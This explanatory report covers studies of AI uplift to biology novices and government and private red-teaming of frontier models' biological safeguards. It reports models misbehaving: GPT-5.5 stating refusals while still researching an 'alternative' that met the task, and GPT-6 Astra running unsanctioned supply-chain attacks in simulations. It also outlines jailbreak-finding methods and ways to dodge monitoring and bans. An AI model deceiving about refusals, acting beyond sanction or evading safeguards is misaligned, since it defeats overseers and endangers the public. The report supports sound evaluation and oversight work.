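*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the models' usefulness rather than the classifiers.

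The tasks used a harmless stand-in to model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

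The researchers had planned for completion rates far higher than they saw, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

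The interval's upper end makes it unlikely that these AI models tripled a novice's chance on a typical task of this kind. But the interval includes a doubling, no effect, and a reduction of about a quarter. It describes an average task, so AI may have helped much more with some steps than with others. For the whole core sequence, the statistical model's estimate of the ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, the top of that range would mean that about 15% of novices with AI finished.

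The interval also doesn't account for conditions the trial left out. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI and no expert help, and a determined group could have more time, training and expert help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

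The AI group had a clearer advantage in partial progress. More people in that group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and the group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, although the trial can't show that.

The trial was independent of any single developer but not of the industry. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded. Each funder had a seat on the advisory board, and both commented on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which made it harder for anyone to choose a convenient one later.

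### Larger gains at a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is nearer 3.5, which is the fairer comparison with the laboratory trial's 1.42.

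On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts without it scored 22.2%. The novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. AI alone often outscored the novices using it, so the novices were sometimes the limiting factor. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given participants the key scientific paper. A model may add less when a novice already has the right document.

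The study was small, with 57 participants, ten of whom took the written and multiple-choice tests. Some participants had experience evaluating or prompting AI models. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication that safeguards had been difficult to get past. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure of the safeguards. It might be, but people who never ran into a safeguard would have given no such indication either, and a safeguard may reasonably allow many questions in a biology test.

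### What participants' transcripts revealed

One explanation for the difference between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn with their hands and that text conveys badly. If so, better models wouldn't change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read participants' AI conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial's DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method of joining them, which required no manual skill.

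Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that many people in the trial's AI group had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. The trial's original coding had made choosing the right materials look easy, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct products, which suggested that most of the failures were in the hands-on work. But in their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original coding implied.

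The AI's advice was often at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and that the older models handled badly written questions less well. The trial therefore offers less lasting reassurance, because developers have since fixed some of the mistakes that held novices back.

This doesn't mean that a 2026 model would have produced a large effect. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more able, and those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. The reanalysis also covers only the AI group, so it can't show how much further participants would have got with better advice than with the internet alone.

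### Why the evidence arrives late

That would take another trial, and no randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing what future studies might find when they published in November 2026. The nearest laboratory evidence from 2026 comes from *ABC-Bench* (2026), which had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot, returned error messages until the instructions ran, and then used the instructions to join pieces of DNA. All three attempts worked, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% upwards. With so few attempts and no novices, the experiment provides little evidence about uplift, but it does suggest that a lack of manual skill may matter less where a robot does the handling.

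The evidence lags because the trial took so long to run and publish. According to METR, four people worked on it full-time for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the transcript analysis nearly nine months after that. Money was a smaller obstacle than finding people who could run such a study. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

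METR's post proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still correspond to what people can do, and using benchmarks for the models released in between. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is possible for a model it runs on its own servers but not for an open-weight one. The post also argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because building good filters takes months.

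Even regular novice trials would not test the higher thresholds, because Critical and CB-2 largely concern how much a model helps skilled people working on something new. According to METR's post, trials with experts would probably be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work could be dangerous and so needs closer oversight.

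## Testing by the British and American government institutes

Experiments close to real weapons work need secure premises and staff cleared to see the results. Governments have both, along with intelligence about real attackers that private testers lack. In Britain and the United States, UK AISI and CAISI do this testing. Developers have given both institutes unusually deep access, but that access is voluntary, and most of what the public knows about the results for biological safeguards comes from the developers themselves.

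### Who has agreed to what

After the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the AI Security Institute recorded that 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements, which TechRepublic covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

The American programme grew on 5 May 2026, when NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue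 under updated memoranda of understanding.

Britain also relies on memoranda. In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director Beaumont (2025) lists government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with the institute.

| Developer | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement since 2024, since renegotiated | Memorandum |
| Anthropic | Agreement since 2024, since renegotiated | Memorandum |
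| Google DeepMind | Agreement announced May 2026 | Research partnership since late 2025 |
| Microsoft | Agreement announced May 2026 | Partnership announced May 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement announced May 2026 | Not on Beaumont's list |
| Cohere | Not in the May 2026 announcement | Memorandum |
| Meta | Had not signed by 24 June 2026 | Agreed to collaborate after the 2023 summit |

These agreements differ in what they cover. Microsoft's explicitly includes safeguards. Its chief responsible AI officer, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, said the work would test the company's frontier models and "assess safeguards". Beaumont describes the Google DeepMind partnership as covering data sharing and alignment research, such as whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. That partnership alone does not show that UK AISI has tested Google's biological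 filters.

Meta is the main American developer missing from the government testing agreements. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted every major American frontier lab as a participant, but Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, and Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, reported that seven weeks later the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models. There appears to have been no announcement since then that Meta has signed. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, and it has published an evaluation of one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

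Under its agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. NIST says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

NIST does not break down the total of 40 evaluations by model or subject, so outsiders cannot tell how many concerned biology. NIST links the versions with reduced safeguards to the study of capabilities, and the total may include many tests of biological filters or very few.

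CAISI's institutional position is also insecure. As of May 2026 it had no permanent basis in law. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed. It has also been renamed twice. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it received a mandate that includes voluntary agreements with developers and help with standards for biosecurity (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The new name matches a directive that federal agencies stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

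Neither institute is known to have an agreement that lets it demand access to a model or delay a release, and neither has powers comparable to those the European Union has to enforce its AI rules. A developer that dislikes the testing can presumably stop cooperating, though a large American company would now attract attention by doing so.

### UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025

Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tried to defeat the biological safeguards on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public account of a government test of biological safeguards.

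The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. They used OpenAI's definition of biological misuse, so they could find where the system failed to enforce the company's rules. The campaign was not designed to assess whether those rules prohibit the right things.

OpenAI gave the institute:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
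- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- configurations with some protections switched off, so that testers could examine one part at a time

OpenAI also disabled account bans for the testers. Testers who can read the monitor's reasoning learn why it caught an attempt, and without bans they can keep trying. Both advantages speed up the search for weaknesses, and OpenAI fairly points out that real attackers have neither.

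UK AISI then attacked a prototype and reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the cycle repeated. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built new configurations as results came in. During this work, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It describes the collaboration as continuous, not tied to any one launch, and does not say that the institute passed or failed either product.

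The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain its classifiers. The testers also found several universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems using manual and automated attacks. OpenAI then used these jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitors.

They also found faults in how OpenAI had assembled the product, which let harmful material enter or leave it without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only the classifier, rather than the whole product as customers receive it, would have missed these faults because the classifier can't block text that never reaches it. OpenAI could fix them by changing the configuration, without training a better filter.

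According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the full moderation system became substantially stronger over the campaign. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. By this account, monitoring would therefore probably detect anyone developing such an attack and eventually lead to a ban.

The closing view describes the effort needed to find a universal attack. It is not a finding that such attacks had become impossible, or even that the testers had stopped finding them. The ban is also a prediction, since OpenAI had switched bans off. The testers could count flags, but they could not watch the company identify an attacker, suspend the account and keep the person out. An attacker might also spread the work over many accounts so that each collects only a few flags.

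OpenAI's account gives no numbers for judging the improvement. It omits the hours that UK AISI spent, the number of universal jailbreaks at the start and the end, and the number of flags a successful attack set off. OpenAI does mention more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing across three campaigns, but describes that as separate work. It disclosed more about a security test that CAISI ran on ChatGPT Agent in July, reporting that CAISI's attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Publishing a success rate and a repair time for the biological findings would probably not help an attacker much either.

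OpenAI employees reportedly kept finding dangerous answers after GPT-5's release, which is consistent with the institute's findings. Safeguards that have been "substantially strengthened" may still not be strong enough, and can still let dangerous answers through. The institute was also looking for methods that defeat the whole system, not for every question that gets a bad answer.

### Anthropic's account, and the institutes' own

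Anthropic published its own account on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's system-level classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, the design of the safeguards, and a record of known weaknesses. The institutes could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and at critical times they spoke to Anthropic's staff every day.

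The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic decided that one of them exposed a whole class of weaknesses, and rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching that one fault. Another came from an automated system that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it until it worked well. Anthropic was still using this second jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published its account of the testing. The account is more candid than OpenAI's about the kinds of attack that worked, but it gives no success rates and no overall verdict from either institute.

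It also never mentions biology. Beaumont's review, written at the end of 2025, describes "end‑to‑end biosecurity red‑teaming" with both companies. According to Beaumont, this revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The review is UK AISI's own account, and it confirms that the biological testing took place and found serious faults. Beaumont doesn't say which company had which faults, how many the companies had fixed, or how good the safeguards were afterwards.

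The institutes' statements from September 2025 contain even less. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to tools and safeguard details that are not public, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. CAISI did the same twelve days later in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Readers therefore cannot use either statement to check the findings the companies reported.

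OpenAI's account of UK AISI's conclusions has some value as evidence. UK AISI welcomed OpenAI's post and linked to it, which it would have been very unlikely to do if the post had misstated its view. But the account is much weaker evidence than a report by UK AISI would be, because OpenAI chose which of the institute's conclusions to include.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take a model off the market over doubts about the model's safeguards, though those doubts concerned hacking rather than biology. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic had an obvious interest in how the events were presented.

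On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone.

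Anthropic then tested the bypass on other models. It reports that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

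The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the decision and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

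The episode shows that a government can have compulsory powers over developers even when its testing agreements are voluntary. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Export controls made his refusal irrelevant. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of such controls against frontier models. A developer negotiating with CAISI now knows that CAISI's parent department can also use export controls.

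It is much less clear what would trigger that tool again. Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before they act, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under its proposal, a jailbreak would be scored on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would take users little further than existing tools and so score low on the first criterion. If CAISI really thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, that is hard to reconcile with the suspension, unless officials acted before CAISI had examined them or gave more weight to something else. CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results, so outsiders can't tell.

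The episode provides almost no evidence about biological safeguards. Anthropic could check the Amazon finding in under three weeks because a tester can run the same prompts on several models and see whether the code works. A report of a biological bypass could not be checked as quickly. The government could presumably use export controls in that case too, but it might have to decide on much less evidence.

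Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biological safeguards substantially. The filters had blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an August update cut those false blocks by about 85%, Hindustan Times reported. An outside test would be particularly useful after a change like this, because the new filter may be better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, or it may simply block fewer of both. Neither institute appears to have published a test of the new version.

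Anthropic promised the government more after June. It will give early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff support and computing power for the tests. It will also share the safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak so that officials can test them independently. The scope of the early access depends on who decides whether a model "materially" advances the frontier. Anthropic has described some of its recent models as no more capable overall than an earlier one, and could exclude them on that basis.

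### What the institutes publish

The institutes used to publish more about individual models. In late 2024 they jointly published their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both reports compared the model's biological capability results with those of earlier models. The Claude report also covered the model's built-in safeguards, which testers got past in most cases.

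| What the institute tested | Institute | What the public learned | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Both | Capability results, including biology, and a safeguard result | The institutes |
| o1, 2024 | Both | Capability results, including biology | The institutes |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | UK AISI | Kinds of fault and repair, and a closing view | OpenAI |
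| Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Both | Kinds of successful attack | Anthropic |
| Cyber safeguards of Fable 5, 2026 | CAISI | A one-sentence verdict | Anthropic |
| Behaviour of GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks, 2026 | UK AISI | A report on unsanctioned attacks | UK AISI |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still publishes results from its tests of frontier models, but its list of red-team work has 14 entries from February 2025 to November 2026, and none mentions biology in its title or summary. The entries include alignment tests of named Claude models and a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also published an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities.

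The institute's publications on safeguards mostly cover methods. It has published principles for evaluating safeguards and a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, covers two years of testing and includes trend figures on universal jailbreaks. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing the report. Readers can use trend figures to judge whether safeguards are improving, but not whether a particular company's current product is safe enough.

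CAISI's public record on biological safeguards is even thinner. Its partnership with the company Scale AI produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in autumn 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, a subject Scale says the government chose. According to FedScoop, Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model got around 67% right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't be trained on them. A biological version would be useful, and Scale says it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

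The White House has meanwhile focused on AI models' hacking ability. In August 2026 it finalised voluntary tests of this ability in the most advanced American models. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) noted that officials had not disclosed the metrics or whether any results would become public. OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's specialists the central role in that testing.

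The institutes have legitimate reasons to publish less about biology now than in 2024. The models are more capable, so a detailed result could be more dangerous, and testers who have seen a safeguard's design probably owe its owner confidentiality. An institute could still publish which version it tested, how long it spent, how many universal jailbreaks it found and how many remained unfixed at release, without describing any of the attacks.

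### Reading the words "tested by UK AISI"

A reader who sees this phrase in a system card can infer that the developer gave the institute some access and that capable people used it. That has some value, because the 2025 campaigns found dozens of faults that might otherwise have stayed in the products, and a company that invites such testers accepts the risk that they will find something embarrassing.

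A reader cannot tell from the phrase "tested by UK AISI" which danger the institute examined. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated cyberattacks, so the phrase is true of Astra, but the published result is not evidence about whether Astra would help someone make a pathogen. Even when the testing concerns biology, it may measure capability and not safeguards.

Testing by an institute does not imply a good result. The institutes look for faults, and neither has published a standard that a product must meet to pass. More testing can also uncover more faults, so a long list of vulnerabilities may come from an unusually open developer rather than an unusually careless one. The reader would need to know what the developer did about the faults, whether the institute checked the fixes, and whether it tested the released version. In 2025, for example, UK AISI tested prototypes and special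 configurations that OpenAI kept changing.

The phrase now does little to distinguish one large developer from another, because most have agreements with at least one institute. An invented example of a more useful statement would be: "UK AISI attacked the launch version for six weeks, found two universal biological jailbreaks, and confirmed that we had closed one before release." This is less flattering than the usual wording, but it tells readers which version was tested, for how long, what was found, and how much was fixed.

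### How independent the institutes are

Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the British institute, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Neither institute sells AI or depends on a developer's fees, which gives them an advantage over a private evaluator that needs its next contract. However, they depend on developers for access, and their governments want other things from the same companies.

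In Britain, the same document sometimes covers both security testing and economic cooperation with developers. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's present name, a remit that includes chemical and biological weapons, and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The later memoranda also cover both work with UK AISI and broader cooperation. A minister who wants investment from a developer has some reason to avoid a public quarrel with it, even if nobody asks the testers to soften a finding.

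CAISI has a similar dual role, since the commerce secretary made it industry's main government contact for testing. It has also been exposed to politics. Its director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days in spring 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials worried about his links to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. A tester's ties to a company he tests are a legitimate concern, but when a political dispute with a developer affects who runs the testing, the centre's findings on that developer are harder to trust, whether favourable or not.

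Britain added to these ties in October 2026, when it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, according to what appears to be the government's own announcement, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Lab is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative, whose other £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

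OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI's share is £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's is up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits cost a developer less than their face value if it has spare capacity, and the Lab can spend them only on that developer's models. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models.

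The Lab's announced purpose is to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports that it also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's text does not list safeguard testing among the initial work. The text refers more broadly to research on risks "enabled by advances in AI". Unless its remit changes, the Lab therefore does not appear to be a new outside check on OpenAI or Anthropic.

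The Lab will be a separate, independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, though the government has yet to announce the committee's details. UK AISI keeps its own budget, which the same package increased by 120 million, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). (The article prints euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.) So the companies' credits do not pay for UK AISI's tests. A less direct worry is that Britain's biosecurity effort will rely partly on tools from two companies whose biological safeguards UK AISI examines, and that specialists in this small field may move between the Lab and UK AISI. Reid also quotes Matt Clifford, who now leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI, praising the Lab.

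None of this shows that UK AISI has withheld a finding to please a company. Its most critical recent report on a named model, the one on simulated attacks by OpenAI's Astra, appeared less than four weeks before the government announced OpenAI's support for the Lab. The institute has not yet published anything comparable on a named company's biological safeguards.

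## Testing by private evaluators before release

Private evaluators lack the institutes' secure premises and intelligence reports, but some publish their findings under their own names. SecureBio, the most visible in biology, has tested a series of OpenAI models before launch. Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra is an unusually well-documented case in which an outsider found a hole in a biological safeguard and the developer closed it before release.

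### The GPT-6.2 Astra engagement

SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026. It tested one checkpoint in several configurations: with the biological classifiers off, railfree, and in three versions with full production safeguards.

SecureBio asked the model hard questions about laboratory biology, set it long tasks that required software tools, and measured its refusals with a question set called BioTIER. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model in open-ended conversation to test its knowledge and see what it would disclose.

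The version without classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and did equally well on a newer edition that is harder to pass with shortcuts. It improved a little on questions about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability. These scores exclude questions the model refused, so they reflect the model's knowledge rather than what a customer could get from it.

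On a task of rebuilding biological AI tools from their scientific papers, the railfree version reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance. It scored 69.8% on the test of evading DNA-order screening, slightly below the 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra's railfree version.

SecureBio delivered its first findings on Friday 30 October, the fifth working day, including the 2.1% refusal rate on screening evasion with the classifiers off. The updated variant that refused every request arrived on 6 November. The final report went to OpenAI on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on Tuesday 17 November.

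### What this proves about each layer

OpenAI's system-level filters blocked every request SecureBio made to the production versions. This is good evidence that the filters recognise such requests in the form SecureBio used, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise disguised ones. It provides no evidence about the model behind the filters.

A system that blocks every request in a test may still fail on others, and a smaller test leaves more room for such failures. For example, a system that fails 6% of the time would block all 50 requests in a test about once in 22 runs, assuming the requests are independent.

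SecureBio noticed that the first variant without filters sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. This is safer than helping with the original, but SecureBio warns that a user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous input.

The fix is harder to interpret. SecureBio confirmed it with the same benchmark that had revealed the fault, so the model may have learned to refuse the whole category of request or only requests that resemble the benchmark's. Testing it on new requests would help distinguish the two. OpenAI may also have known about the missing refusals before the report, since the published timeline shows only that the fix came after it.

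The result without safeguards shows that the underlying model was good at the task throughout, and that only the filters and refusals kept customers from using that ability. A score near 70% still measures ability at only one of the many steps towards a weapon.

### Earlier reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio had less access to GPT-5.5 than to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its GPT-5.5 report (SecureBio, 2026) describes testing two checkpoints between 2 and 9 April, both with the biological filters off. The report gives no results from a railfree version, so the model's refusals interfered with measuring its ability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a launch candidate with the filters off and a railfree version of the same checkpoint.

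| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access 2 to 9 April 2026 | Before a limited release on 26 June 2026 | Access from 26 October, final report 13 November 2026 |
| Versions tested | Two checkpoints, filters off | Launch candidate with filters off; railfree version | Filters off; railfree; full production safeguards |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | About 54% | About 61% |
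| Evading DNA-order screening | Wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at an older version of the task | Launch candidate refused; railfree version set a record | First variant refused 2.1%, updated variant refused all; railfree version scored 69.8% |
| Main limit | No systematic attempt at jailbreaks | BioTIER run only after the limited release | Knowledge scores exclude refused questions |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on the four knowledge tests except one, who had answered just two questions. Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. They found that the model would discuss concepts but tended to withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the model could help a novice, but an experienced person might still use it to choose a line of research. Presenting a request as benign sometimes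 weakened the refusals.

GPT-5.5 also gave useful answers while appearing to refuse. On one protein design planning task, it stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. Counting refusal statements would therefore overestimate the protection. In April, SecureBio classed a partial answer that cited safety concerns as a refusal. If SecureBio used the same rule in November, GPT-6.2 Astra could have been scored as refusing every request even if it partly answered some of them.

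GPT-5.6 Sol beat all earlier models on three of the four knowledge tests. When it rebuilt biological AI tools, its versions achieved on average 82% of the originals' published performance. The version of the model without guardrails reliably found a way past one commercial screening system, though SecureBio judged that a malicious person would find the approach inconvenient.

SecureBio also concluded from its experts' conversations that the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although it still needed a person's judgement. This is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it is an informed opinion, because the conversations weren't part of a controlled trial that could measure uplift.

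Safeguards got less attention than capabilities in that engagement. SecureBio ran BioTIER only after selected organisations had the model, so the result came too late to inform the limited release. The model refused 66% of the high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. By the time of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio was testing production safeguards before launch.

### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's own rules

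AEF-1 is a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations of AI. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators whose launch event listed speakers from SecureBio, METR, RAND and the research nonprofit Transluce. The current text dates from December 2025. Evaluators, including SecureBio, wrote these conditions for their own work.

According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, an evaluator needs to be able to ask the model open-ended questions and, ideally, to examine its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, enough time, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

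SecureBio has published how it applies AEF-1, along with further rules of its own.

| Rule | Failure it guards against | Can a reader tell that SecureBio followed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a version close to the product and for one without safeguards, and list the versions tested | Mistaking a refusal for ignorance, or testing something that customers never get | Partly. The report lists the versions, but only the developer knows how closely they match the product |
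| Allow enough time; AEF-1 says that at least 20 business days are often necessary | Missing faults through haste | Yes, if the report gives dates |
| Accept no funding that depends on the results, and disclose any funding | Paying for a good result | Partly. The reader sees the disclosure but not the contract |
| Choose the methods | A developer steering tests away from a weak point | Rarely, because private discussions about scope leave little trace |
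| Control the analysis and the write-up | A developer softening the conclusions | Partly. Readers can compare the report with the system card but cannot see the drafts |
| Redact only hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and state whether the cuts affect the conclusions | A developer hiding a bad result as a trade secret | Only by trusting the statement |
| Keep some test items private and compare scores on them with scores on the shared items | A developer training the model on the test | Only if SecureBio publishes the comparison |
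| Publish its own report alongside the developer's | A developer quoting a finding out of context | Yes |

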